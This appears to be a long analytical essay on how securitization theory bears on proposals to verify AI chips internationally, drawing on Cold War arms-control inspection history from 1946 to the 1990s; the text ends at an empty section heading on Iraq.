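# Securitization of AI hardware and the prospects for international compute verification

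## Securitization theory and compute verification explained

In international relations, securitization is the process by which people come to treat an issue as a threat to survival and so accept measures they would refuse in ordinary politics. It is unrelated to the financial practice of bundling loans into tradable securities. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the standard version of the theory in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. Scholars have since applied the theory to migration, disease, climate change and, more recently, artificial intelligence.

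Compute verification is a newer and more practical idea than securitization theory. Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models, and most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. If two governments agree to limit some kind of AI development, each will want to know whether the other is complying. The chips are one place to look, because they are physical objects that can be counted, located and checked.

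A chip that reports on its user may reassure one government but look like a spying tool to another. Officials have begun to describe such reporting features as threats to sovereignty. It takes some theory and a little arithmetic to determine whether this language causes governments to refuse verification or only justifies refusals they would have made anyway.

### How an issue becomes a security issue

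Buzan and Wæver's approach is called the "Copenhagen School" because they worked at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute. In the 1990s a new generation of scholars wanted the word "security" to cover poverty, human rights and the environment as well as military matters. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), a short guide to the theory, explains that the Copenhagen scholars objected because the word brings in the state and its emergency practices, so using it more widely might only spread those practices. They kept the old meaning, survival, and asked who succeeds in presenting an issue as a matter of survival and what follows.

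They place issues on a scale from non-political to political to securitized. Governments leave non-political issues alone, while political issues require laws, budgets and public debate. Once an issue is securitized, the usual rules no longer bind the people who deal with it. Issues can move along the scale in both directions.

Securitization begins with a securitizing actor, someone with enough standing to be listened to, such as a minister, a general or a party leadership. The actor declares that a referent object, meaning the thing under threat, faces destruction. The referent object is often the state, but it can be a national language, an industry or a species, as long as listeners grant that it has a claim to survive. This declaration is called a securitizing move. Under the 1998 definition, securitization has taken place only when the relevant audience accepts that the danger is existential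 and that ordinary procedure cannot deal with it. That acceptance gives the actor room for exceptional measures, which range from secrecy and emergency spending to detention without trial and war.

Securitization theory draws on the philosopher J. L. Austin's account of speech acts, utterances that change the world instead of describing it. For example, a couple who say "I do" at a wedding are getting married by saying it. According to the theory, a government that successfully calls something an existential threat likewise turns it into a security issue, whatever it was before.

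Securitization theory does not depend on whether a threat is real. Traffic accidents kill far more people each year than terrorists do, as Critical Legal Thinking points out, yet only terrorism has brought large-scale surveillance programmes and wars. The theory's neutrality is convenient because it lets an analyst study the claim that a chip contains a back door, hidden access for someone other than the owner, without first opening the chip. It is also a weakness, because someone eventually has to open the chip to find out whether the claim is true.

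E-International Relations' *Racism and the Politics of Fear at the US-Mexico Border* applies the theory to migration, and one episode at that border has all the parts. On 15 February 2019 President Donald Trump declared a national emergency, after Congress had refused him the money he wanted for a wall. Trump was the securitizing actor. The referent object was the country, its territory and its people, and the threat was what he called an invasion of drugs, traffickers and gangs. The exceptional measure was to spend on the wall money that Congress had approved for military construction. The audience was Congress. Both houses voted to end the emergency, but Trump vetoed their resolution and the House fell short of the two-thirds majority needed to override him, so the measure went ahead even though most legislators had rejected the move.

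Routines and policy instruments can also securitize an issue, as speeches can. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a 2016 survey of the field by Thierry Balzacq, Sarah Léonard and Jan Ruzicka, discusses research on them at length. Didier Bigo found that police, border guards and intelligence officers had come to handle migration, asylum, terrorism and drug trafficking as one continuous problem. Tugba Basaran showed that waiting zones in airports, which look like exceptions to the rule of law, often rest on banal laws. Officials can similarly use a procurement list or an export licence form to treat a piece of hardware as dangerous for years before any minister makes a speech about it.

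### Whose acceptance counts

The border episode also illustrates the part of securitization theory that critics have attacked most strongly, the role of the audience. In the theory, an issue becomes a security issue only when the audience accepts it as one, but the 1998 book is vague about who the audience is and what counts as acceptance. Wæver conceded that the term "audience" needs "a better definition and probably differentiation". Stritzel (2007) complained that the school had only begun to turn its idea into a comprehensive theory, and saw two incompatible centres of gravity in it, the speech act and the audience. The audience hardly matters if the word "security" has force of its own, which it cannot have if the audience decides.

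Most replies have drawn finer distinctions. Mark Salter proposed that a securitizing actor faces several audiences (popular, elite, technocratic, scientific), each with its own expectations. Balzacq responded by looking for the enabling audience, the one whose consent empowers the actor to act. Paul Roe, writing on the British decision to invade Iraq in 2003, separated moral support from formal support, since Tony Blair won the vote in Parliament without ever winning over the public. Formal support also explains the border wall, in a way, because the law required only a House minority large enough to sustain a veto. In chip policy, the enabling audience is probably small, perhaps a legislative committee, a licensing agency, or the handful of companies that buy most of the hardware.

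The success of securitization is hard to measure. One proposal is to treat a change of policy as the sign that securitization has happened, but policies change by degrees. *‘Securitization’ revisited* also finds that the literature favours successful cases, which makes success look easy. Vuori (2024), in *Chinese Macrosecuritization*, partly resolves the difficulty by separating the success of a securitizing move from the success of the policy that follows. A move succeeds when it changes the status of an issue, but the policy can still go badly, as the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq did after the United States had persuaded allies and even competitors to treat terrorism as a threat to all. He and Feng (2026), in *Strategic desecuritization under asymmetry*, go further and distinguish the securitizing move, full securitization, and the effects on security. This distinction matters for chips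 because officials and legislators can issue many warnings without obtaining a single exceptional measure. A reasonable test is whether a government can now do something that it could not have justified before the warning.

Context matters as well as audience. Balzacq contrasts an internalist view, on which the speech act changes its own context, with an externalist view, on which the context determines who can speak about security and which claims are believed. Few scholars now ignore the externalist view. For example, a warning about secret access in imported equipment will persuade more people in a country that has recently caught a foreign intelligence service tampering with such equipment.

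Securitization theory grew out of European democracies, but Vuori argues that the leaders of a one-party state such as China also need to persuade people, because they too have to safeguard their legitimacy. Vuori also argues that security speech has more uses than the 1998 book described. Leaders can use it to put an issue on the agenda, justify an act in advance or after the fact, tighten control, or deter. Under Mao Zedong, the Chinese word for security, *anquan*, carried little political force, and leaders invoked "counter-revolution" where those elsewhere invoked "national security". An analyst who searched Mao's speeches only for the word "security" would therefore miss some of the most violent securitizations of the twentieth century. A 1997 revision of the penal code replaced counter-revolutionary crimes with crimes of "jeopardizing national security" and kept death as the maximum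 penalty.

Vuori concludes that these local forms share a single logic. Other scholars, including Felix Ciută and Cai Wilkinson, deny that security has any single logic independent of context. The dispute matters for interpreting official warnings about chips. When a Chinese regulator warns about a foreign product, as in the July 2025 summons of the American chipmaker Nvidia over its H20 chip, the audience may be domestic buyers, the supplier, a foreign government or all of them. A Western reader who looks only for a persuaded public will miss these audiences.

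Lene Hansen and Helen Nissenbaum argued in *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School* (2009) that security speech about computer networks has three features of its own. It relies on scenarios of cascading disaster that have not yet happened, ties those scenarios to users' everyday experience, and gives authority to technical experts, which they called technification. Because most people cannot judge whether a network is safe, experts become securitizing actors themselves, and their claims seem neutral in a way that a politician's do not.

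*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) adds a reason why this should work especially well for advanced AI. People who use a technology every day form concrete impressions of it that can counter an abstract story of threat, but the public has no such impressions of a system kept behind a security perimeter. The argument is theoretical and is about AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system with human-level ability across the board). It also applies to chips, whose circuits are a few nanometres wide, because almost nobody can tell from direct experience that a chip lacks a hidden function. Engineers can ease fears by taking a suspect chip apart and finding nothing, although that never quite proves that nothing is there.

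### Humanity as referent object, and the way back

Buzan and Wæver later used the term macrosecuritization for securitization on behalf of something larger than a state, such as a civilisation or the human species. Their four examples were the Cold War, the campaign against nuclear weapons, climate change and the war on terror. Macrosecuritizations group smaller securitizations together and rank them. They also lack the legal support available for national security. Most states have laws for a national emergency, whereas a declaration of global emergency mainly expresses alarm and gives officials no new powers.

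Macrosecuritization, which frames a danger as a threat to all of humanity, can support verification because fear of a common danger is an argument for admitting inspectors. Appeals to national security usually strengthen a state's claim to keep outsiders away from its facilities. Vuori notes that the case for treating nuclear weapons as a threat to humanity led its proponents to argue that states should surrender some of their sovereignty.

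By most accounts, that argument rarely wins. In a 2023 study, the late Nathan Sears examined ten cases, from the international control of atomic energy in the 1940s to biodiversity loss and AI. Gideon Futerman, in *Against Aschenbrenner*, summarises the result: attempts to protect humanity failed where the great powers could not agree that the threat to everyone came first, and national framings prevailed. Sears did find at least partial successes on the ozone hole, nuclear winter, nuclear non-proliferation and biological weapons. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, by Uchaev and Kvartalnov, counts no success for nuclear weapons or climate change. The difference seems to be mostly about what counts as success, since a treaty that slows the spread of a weapon improves on an arms race but falls short of abolition. *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*,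 a summary of a 2026 journal article on the history of the bomb, raises a further difficulty. When nuclear weapons were new, people disagreed about whether they endangered humanity at all, as they do about AI now.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that national and humanity-wide framings can be compatible. They point out that states gave up their biological weapons programmes for national security reasons and only afterwards negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention. Similarly, a government that fears terrorists with AI-designed pathogens may impose safeguards that also protect its neighbours. The two framings conflict when the perceived threat is a rival who might win a race. On their account, the choice of referent object matters less than the threat that actors name. This account is a more useful guide than Sears's for predicting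 how a government will respond to an inspection proposal.

Issues can also come back from emergency treatment to ordinary bargaining, which the Copenhagen School calls desecuritization and generally prefers. (Critics reply that some problems, climate change above all, could do with more urgency.) Hansen sorted the routes back into four forms, and each has a plausible counterpart in a dispute over chips:

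- *Change through stabilization*: the wider conflict remains possible, but the parties discuss this issue in other terms. Two rivals might treat chip inspection as a customs matter.
- *Replacement*: another issue takes over as the threat.
- *Rearticulation*: the parties resolve the original threat, for instance by redesigning the device.
- *Silencing*: the issue drops off the agenda because those who feel insecure lose their voice in it.

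Vuori adds pre-emptive rebuttal, in which an actor denies that something is a security issue before others accept that it is one. In a subtler case described by He and Feng, Pacific island states won attention and money by presenting climate change as a security threat in their 2018 Boe Declaration. Under great-power rivalry, such language can also draw in stronger states, whose own security agendas then crowd out those of the states that first raised the alarm. He and Feng interpret the islands' later diplomacy as a response to this problem, an attempt to keep the urgency while narrowing the security language. A middle-sized country that wanted chip verification without being used in other states' technology rivalry might find that diplomacy worth studying.

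### What studies of AI and semiconductors have found

Research on the securitization of AI itself is recent and rather uneven. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded 25 American texts from government, technical organisations and the press. In the government texts they found a threat grammar, used to name an adversary and call for urgent defence, and a risk grammar, used to describe conditions that could lead to harm and call for precaution and regulation. The contrast shows in the 2019 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which mentions China 696 times, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. "Militarization" made up 10.67% of the coded passages in the report and 1.60% in the order, while "regulation" made up 3.34% and 20.32% respectively. Technical organisations mostly spoke of danger to humanity.

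Counting codes in 25 documents cannot show that anyone was persuaded, so the study is better evidence of securitizing moves than of successful securitization. One of its claims contradicts the common view that security framing is simply an obstacle. The authors argue that a rule requiring developers to report large training runs fits within normal politics, much as similar rules do for drugs and aircraft, but that a scheme to register, monitor and control every AI system above some level of capability "would likely require a prior securitization of AI". If they are right, the most demanding forms of verification will not come about without alarm about some threat, and it matters which threat.

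Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, conclude that the EU, the US and China use a common vocabulary to govern different objects, a condition they call structural incommensurability. They built word networks from EU, US and Chinese policy texts from 2023 to 2025, linking terms that occur within 15 words of each other more often than chance would predict. The closest neighbour of "safety" was "health" in the EU texts, "robustness" in the American texts and "stability" in the Chinese texts, where *anquan* means both safety and security.

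Word distances are weak evidence for such a large conclusion. The texts are of different kinds (a binding statute, an executive order, a diplomatic initiative), and the method specially protected links involving "AI" and "safety", which makes those words more prominent. Still, the finding should worry anyone who hopes to build an agreement on the shared word "safety". It also suggests a reason to prefer hardware as the subject of an agreement, since a number of chips means the same thing in Brussels, Washington and Beijing.

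Yıldız (2026), in *Küresel Teknoloji Liderliği Rekabetinde Yarı İletkenler* (roughly, "semiconductors in the competition for global technology leadership"), finds that the United States and China have both made every stage of the chip supply chain a matter of national security, but cite different threats. American officials name China, while Chinese officials have avoided naming the United States and present dependence on foreign technology as the danger. Xi Jinping has called foreign control of technology the "greatest hidden danger". The exceptional measures differ accordingly. Washington restricted exports, most broadly in October 2022, while Beijing spent money, including three rounds of a state chip fund worth 21.8, 30 and 47.5 billion dollars.

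Yıldız does not discuss verification, but the contrast implies that if dependence is the threat, even a reporting device that works exactly as claimed is a problem for China when it is in an American chip, because it deepens a dependence that the leadership has promised to end. The device might not be a problem in a Chinese chip.

Security arguments can also serve the commercial interests of those who make them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) traces how national security became an argument against regulating American AI companies, from Vice President JD Vance's warnings about "hostile foreign adversaries" at the Paris summit in February 2025 to the companies' own submissions to the government. Amazon wrote in its submission that economic and national security were "best served by policies that enhance technological dynamism and open markets". Such claims aren't necessarily false,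 but the companies' commercial interest in them is a reason to examine them more closely.

### Why chips can be counted and checked

Anyone who has an AI model's files can copy them, and the data and algorithms behind the model are just as easy to share. Advanced chips, by contrast, have to be manufactured, which involves firms on several continents. Yıldız reports that no single country can carry out every stage. As of 2021, one Dutch company, ASML, was the only supplier of the machines that print circuits at the 7-nanometre level and below. With so few producers, sales records can in principle show how many chips exist and who first bought them. Large training runs also need chips in quantities that are hard to hide.

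How large? Suppose an agreement forbids any training run above 10^26 operations, the level at which Biden's 2023 order required developers to report. Take a chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, about what Nvidia's H100 manages in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. No run keeps its chips fully busy, so assume 40% utilisation. The number of chips needed is the total work divided by what one chip gets through in the time available:

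chips = 10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 × seconds)

In a hundred days, or 8.64 million seconds, each chip completes about 3.46 × 10^21 operations, so the run needs about 29,000 chips. At the H100's maximum of 700 watts each, they would draw about 20 megawatts before cooling and networking, as much as a small town. Someone with 1,000 hidden H100s would need almost eight years to complete the same run. An inspector therefore only needs to be fairly sure that no undeclared stock comes near the tens of thousands, and does not have to find every chip in a country.

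Compute verification has to establish how many chips a party has, where they are, and at least roughly what they are being used for. A chip count alone is not enough. A company with 100,000 declared chips could perform 3.5 × 10^26 operations in the same hundred days, and whether it breaks the agreement depends on how it uses the chips. It might be serving customers with a finished model, training many small models, or training one large model that the agreement forbids.

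Some compute verification needs no access to facilities. Satellites can pick out a large data centre and its cooling equipment, and arms controllers call such monitoring from outside a state's territory "national technical means". Location verification covers any method of confirming where a chip is, from timed signals to audits and owners' declarations. Attestation is a signed statement that hardware produces about its own identity, state or activity. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature of the chip or its attached equipment that reports on use or limits it. Designs for all of these vary widely in how much they reveal about the owner's business.

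Chip counts are an imperfect basis for verifying limits on computing. Switching a chip to 8-bit arithmetic roughly doubles its speed, so a violator needs about half as many. Better algorithms reach the same capability with fewer operations, so a fixed limit on operations becomes less restrictive every year unless the parties revise it. Sales records help little with chips that a country designs and makes for itself. Chips can still be counted, but a count made today is a less reliable guide to what their owner can do next year.

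### Denying compute and checking a promise

The same chip feature can serve two different purposes, the first of which is denial. The United States requires licences for the export of advanced chips to China, and chips that reveal their location would help American officials find smuggled ones. The Chinese user of such a chip has made no promise and receives nothing in return. If the chip can also be shut down on command, the user depends on a rival's goodwill to keep using it.

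The second purpose is to check a promise both sides have made. Both have chips that report, and both see the results. Each is willing to reveal information about itself because it learns something about the other. A report of a problem leads to questions and perhaps an inspection, under rules the parties wrote together.

Enforcing an export ban and verifying a treaty differ in who is bound, who gets the data and what happens after a bad report, but they can use the same hardware, and commentators often conflate them. A government cannot tell from a location circuit which purpose it serves, and one that has met such circuits only as tools of denial has little reason to believe that the next one is for its benefit. A Chinese objection to tracking features in exported American chips is therefore weak evidence of how China would respond to a reciprocal proposal.

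### Three explanations for a refusal

If a government refuses verification and says it threatens national sovereignty, one explanation is that this framing itself caused the refusal. Wæver compared securitization to raising the stakes of a bet, because once leaders have declared an issue a matter of survival, backing down is far more damaging to them than before. Officials who might have negotiated the details of an inspection can no longer risk being seen to negotiate.

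Another explanation is self-interest. The government wants to protect its own chipmakers, or to withhold its consent until it gets something in return, and it cites security because that is the most respectable reason available. Wæver also saw this possibility, writing that those in power "can always try to use the instrument of securitization" to gain control of an issue.

Alternatively, the risk may be real. A device that reports on a data centre gives intruders another target. Whoever steals its keys may learn where a country's most valuable computers are and when they are busy, and a remote shutdown feature would be an attractive target at the start of a war. Securitization theory is of little help here because, by design, it does not address whether a threat is real, so engineers have to settle that question.

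All three produce the same speeches, so the speeches cannot tell them apart. What a government does when circumstances change is more informative.

| What changes | If framing drives the refusal | If interest drives it | If technical risk drives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers remove the feature that officials objected to | Refusal continues, perhaps with a new objection | Refusal continues while home producers need shelter or a better offer may come | Refusal ends or narrows |
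| The other side offers trade concessions | Little movement, since leaders fear the charge of surrender | Refusal softens | Little movement |
| Leaders drop the language of threat while the device stays the same | Refusal softens | Little movement | Little movement |
| Home-made chips become good enough to replace imports | Little movement | Refusal of foreign chips hardens | Little movement |

The timing of a refusal also helps distinguish between the explanations. A refusal after months of public alarm fits the first, one after a tariff dispute fits the second, and one after a published flaw fits the third, although governments often learn of unpublished flaws.

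A government that bans a reporting feature in foreign chips and installs the same feature in its own may be judging the technical risk correctly, because the danger of a back door depends largely on who holds the key. This difference in treatment is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the security argument is a pretext. A better test is how officials respond to a foreign design whose keys no foreigner controls and whose workings the buyer's engineers can inspect. If they refuse that as well, technical risk becomes hard to believe as the main reason.

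The explanations can also reinforce one another. For example, officials can use a real flaw to raise an alarm, which leads to subsidies for domestic chipmakers, who then have a reason to sustain the alarm after engineers have repaired the flaw. Knowing the original cause is then little help in working out what would end the refusal, and the more useful evidence is of what sustains it now.

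## Arms control from 1946 to the 1990s, when inspection was first refused as spying and later accepted

The United States and the Soviet Union argued about inspection for more than forty years. In 1961 Soviet diplomats said that the West wanted inspectors only to plant spies. In 1988 the Soviet government let American inspectors move in beside one of its missile factories. Between those years the leaders, the weapons, the instruments and the terms on offer all changed, which makes the dispute a good case for testing the three explanations of a refusal (framing, interest and real technical risk).

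### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its representative on the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority to own or manage the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry and inspect the rest. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls worked. Most of the plan came from an earlier American report, but Baruch added the rules on punishment. According to OSTI's *International Control*, a history from the US Department of Energy, he wanted violators to face "immediate and certain" penalties that no member of the Security Council could veto.

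Baruch called the plan "the last, best hope of earth", a very clear case of macrosecuritization (security speech on behalf of all humanity). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded by proposing a convention to prohibit the weapons themselves.

Stalin's own papers suggest that the Soviet Union did not flatly refuse inspectors in 1946. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* discusses cables in which his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, proposed permanent international control with "special inspection bodies" on 7 November, and Stalin approved the idea two days later. The bodies would have come under the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. A scientific adviser had warned in October that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether, so the offer may have been mostly for show. On 30 December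 the commission adopted Baruch's report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council blocked it.

Stalin's and Truman's interests explain this failure better than fear of inspectors does. Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Truman, according to *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, was only half persuaded of the case for international control. Better inspection procedures probably would not have changed either man's position.

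### Open Skies, 1955

At the Geneva summit on 21 July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange blueprints of their military establishments and photograph each other's territory from the air. Nikita Khrushchev gave his answer at the buffet afterwards, which the American ambassador Bohlen (1955) recorded as "100 percent negative" in *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva*. Khrushchev said that the flights would only let each side's intelligence services confirm the fragments of information they already had.

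Eisenhower then told Marshal Georgy Zhukov that during the war Zhukov would have given a great many rubles for good aerial photographs of the enemy's positions. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed that this was true in wartime. Eisenhower meant the remark as an argument for his plan, since such photographs would also warn of a surprise attack and could reassure a country that none was coming. But he had conceded the objection that they could help a country plan an attack.

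A week later Eisenhower told his National Security Council that Khrushchev had also called the plan impractical and primarily propaganda. The record of that meeting, the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955), shows that Khrushchev had a rival scheme, in which inspectors at ports and airports would watch for army movements. Eisenhower offered to accept it if the Soviets accepted his, and got no reply. The Office of the Historian's *U-2 Incident* therefore overstates the Soviet position when it describes a policy of rejecting international inspections "in any form". The Soviets refused aircraft that would photograph everything, but they were at least ready to propose inspectors who would see a few agreed places.

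Some Americans were suspicious too. Senator William Knowland pictured hundreds of Soviet planes dropping nuclear bombs during their "peaceful" flights over the United States.

From 1956 the Americans photographed the Soviet Union anyway, from U-2 aircraft that flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach. President George H. W. Bush revived the Open Skies idea in 1989, according to the Federation of American Scientists' page *Open Skies*, and NATO and former Warsaw Pact states signed an Open Skies Treaty in 1992. By then satellites had been photographing both countries for three decades, so aircraft could reveal much less that was new.

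### How many inspections a year?

The public argument over a nuclear test ban, which lasted from 1958 to 1963, was mainly about the number of on-site inspections. Scientists from both blocs met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 to work out how to detect cheating. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, report that the scientists concluded a network of 170 control posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. But underground explosions look like earthquakes on a seismograph, so when the readings could not distinguish the two, inspectors would have to visit the site.

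American officials set their first figure at about 20 inspections a year so that they could visit a fifth of each year's unidentified events on Soviet territory. The table shows the bargaining that followed, based on Burr and Montford, Time's *Test Ban Chronology* and a newspaper report of April 1963, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*.

| Date | United States and Britain | Soviet Union |
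|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 a year | 3 a year |
| November 1961 | 20 a year | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 a year | 2 or 3 a year |
| February 1963 | 7 a year | 2 or 3 a year |
| April 1963 | About 30 over seven years | 2 or 3 a year, with hints of withdrawal |
| July 1963 | Inspections dropped along with underground tests | None |

The jump in December 1962 came partly from a misunderstanding. Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, had held two informal talks with a Soviet deputy foreign minister without an interpreter, and the Soviets came away believing he had offered two to four inspections. Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy on 19 December to accept. Dean insisted he had said eight to ten, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. The following spring, Khrushchev complained to the American editor Norman Cousins that he had persuaded his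 ministers to accept three inspections and Washington had then asked for more.

The last gap, between three and seven inspections, is hard to explain by espionage alone. Seven visits give a spy more chances than three, but a state that can survive three can presumably survive seven. Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five if the two sides could agree on how inspectors would work, which they never did, so the dispute over the number was partly a dispute over inspection methods. Politics at home also mattered. Conservative senators wanted an ironclad system, and Khrushchev had said that more than three inspections would amount to spying, so he could hardly accept a fourth without seeming to let spies in. The framing account helps explain this part of the gap.

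But the Soviets also had reason to fear inspection. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Washington was asking for visits partly because American scientists had overestimated how hard it was to tell explosions from earthquakes. But Eisenhower also saw inspection as a way to open Soviet society to "qualified observers", which is close to what the Soviets accused him of.

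Negotiators got around the dispute over inspections by banning tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect them from outside. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, leaving out underground tests removed the need for the inspections that worried the Kremlin. The Moscow talks then took 12 days. This seems to fit a refusal based on technical risk, which ends when negotiators remove the thing objected to. Dropping inspections made agreement possible, but Khrushchev also needed other reasons to sign, since he had turned down the same limited treaty until the late spring of 1963. Before he accepted it, the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, Kennedy had made a conciliatory speech that Khrushchev admired, and Khrushchev had fallen out with China, which he could isolate by signing.

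The price was high. Both countries moved their tests underground and went on developing new warheads.

### The 1972 rule on satellites

In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both sides' numbers of missiles and bombers, with inspectors to check, but the Soviets refused. In May 1972, at the end of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed an agreement that froze missile launchers for five years and a treaty that limited anti-missile defences. Neither accord allowed inspectors. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) credits satellites for the different outcome. Satellites could count silos and submarines, though not the missiles inside, and the negotiators limited what satellites could count.

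Both 1972 agreements allow each side to use its own "national technical means", chiefly satellites, to check compliance. Neither side may interfere with the other's means or deliberately conceal things from them. The two governments had therefore agreed to protect each other's spying from above, which Khrushchev had refused outright in 1955.

Neither text says "satellite" or "espionage", and the United States did not publicly admit that it photographed the Soviet Union from orbit until 1978. The bland wording let both governments treat the practice as routine administration, which is close to what securitization theorists mean by desecuritization, a return to ordinary bargaining. But the Soviets already had an interest in accepting satellite reconnaissance. They had campaigned against it at the United Nations until 1963, by which time they had some reconnaissance satellites of their own.

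Satellite monitoring may have been necessary for the 1972 agreement, but it does not fully explain why the two sides wanted one. A freeze in 1964 would have locked the Soviets into a large disadvantage in missiles, whereas by 1972 they had roughly caught up. Maurer (2018) argues more broadly in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that successful agreements serve several purposes at once. On this reading, supporters of the 1972 treaty on missile defences sought disarmament, stability and military advantage together, without having to choose among them.

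### Seismic stations and factory gates, 1986 to 1987

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration declined, arguing in part that nobody could verify a ban. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismic stations near each country's main test site. By July American seismologists had instruments running at Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan, roughly 200 kilometres from the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk.

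Khrushchev had already offered two or three automatic seismic stations, known as black boxes, in 1962, but Kennedy refused because his scientists wanted many more. In 1986, for the first time, foreigners came to tend the instruments, close to one of the most secret places in the country, and Soviet officials called them scientists. Because the American partner was a private group, neither government had to concede a point of principle. Seismographs are also fairly unintrusive, since they record ground tremors and very little else. But that was just as true in 1962, so the new Soviet leader explains the change better than the instrument does.

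The Soviet military resisted inspection. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the General Staff, objected that inspectors in Europe would see how weak and disorganised some Soviet divisions were. The civilians outvoted him and sent him to help negotiate the inspections. That September, in Stockholm, the Soviet Union and 34 other states agreed to admit inspectors of military activities in Europe, with no right of refusal. No state had to accept more than three inspections a year, the same number Khrushchev had once offered.

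The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 went much further. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the two sides destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. The missiles' mobile launchers could move at night, so satellites alone could not verify the ban. The treaty allowed 20 short-notice inspections a year (the number the Soviets had rejected in 1960) for the first three years, 15 for the next five and 10 for the last five. Each side could also permanently station up to 30 inspectors at the gates of one of the other's factories, the Americans at Votkinsk in the Urals and the Soviets at Magna in Utah.

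The plant at Votkinsk made the SS-25, a missile the treaty permitted, but its first stage closely resembled that of the SS-20, which the treaty banned. Inspectors could have told the two apart by opening every canister, but this would have exposed the design of a missile still in service. American engineers therefore built a scanner that X-rayed only enough of the canister to measure the second stage, where the two missiles differed. The Soviets watched its use closely and later accused the Americans of taking images a few centimetres larger than agreed.

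The Americans had also become wary of inspections by then. In the first round of talks, which broke down in 1983, they had demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". When it seemed that Moscow might agree, officials in Washington realised that Soviet inspectors would get the same access to American stealth and radar plants. Someone pointed out that the inspectors could even demand to see a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA recommended doing without inspections altogether. In 1987 the Americans asked for inspectors to stay at the gates of missile plants, although Soviet negotiators were offering to let them inside.

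By then Gorbachev wanted to cut military spending, the narrower inspections put fewer secrets at risk, and his colleagues had come to doubt what their own security establishment told them. His foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, later wrote that opposition to inspection had been "basically an effort to hide our weaknesses and inadequacies". He meant weaknesses that would embarrass the officials in charge, more than ones an enemy could exploit. Wæver had allowed for this kind of self-interest.

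### Managed access and information barriers

Arms controllers concluded from such episodes that an inspector should learn the answer to one question and as little else as possible. The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993 and in force since 1997, turned this idea into a procedure called managed access. Any member can demand a challenge inspection at any site on another member's territory, declared or not. The accused state cannot refuse, although three-quarters of the convention's Executive Council can block a frivolous request within 12 hours.

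The accused state can control what inspectors see. It may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit chemical tests to showing only whether substances listed in the convention are present. If a site has 100 rooms, it may ask the inspectors to pick some of them at random. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it hides has nothing to do with chemical weapons. It must admit the inspectors to the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country.

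The procedure answered an objection that American officials had raised as early as 1984, when the intelligence agencies, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the State Department opposed opening every government facility to inspection on the basis of a complaint alone. One weakness is the delay, which gives a violator more than four days to clean up. Chemists can often, but not always, find traces after that. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first quarter-century, so nobody knows how well managed access would work in a real dispute.

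Nuclear warheads need something stricter, because even a brief measurement can reveal a design. The energies of a warhead's gamma rays show which isotopes it contains and something about their amounts. An information barrier protects these details by sealing the detector and its computer in a box. The computer compares the readings with thresholds both sides agreed on in advance, and the inspector sees only a green or red light. From 1996 to 2002, American, Russian and International Atomic Energy Agency specialists developed such systems under the Trilateral Initiative. The systems checked whether a container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether there was more than a set amount.

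The host will worry that a box built by the inspectors stores or transmits the readings, while the inspectors will worry that a box built by the host shows a green light whatever it measures. The usual solution is for the two sides to design the box jointly, keep its electronics very simple and make several copies. The inspectors pick one copy at random to use and another to take apart. This process is laborious, and no treaty has yet relied on it for warheads.

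In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method that avoids recording the secret. Suppose the inspectors have a reference warhead they trust, taken from a missile on duty, and want to know whether another object is identical. The host secretly loads each detector in a set with a starting count. If a real warhead would add N counts to a detector, the host loads it with M − N, where M is a total that both sides know. After exposure to a real warhead every detector reads M, apart from random noise, so the readings reveal nothing about N. A fake would leave some detectors above M and others below. The host might try to load false starting counts to match a fake, but the inspectors decide at random which set of detectors goes with which object, so the false set may end up beside the real warhead, where its readings would differ from M and expose the fraud.

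### Inspectors and spies in Iraq

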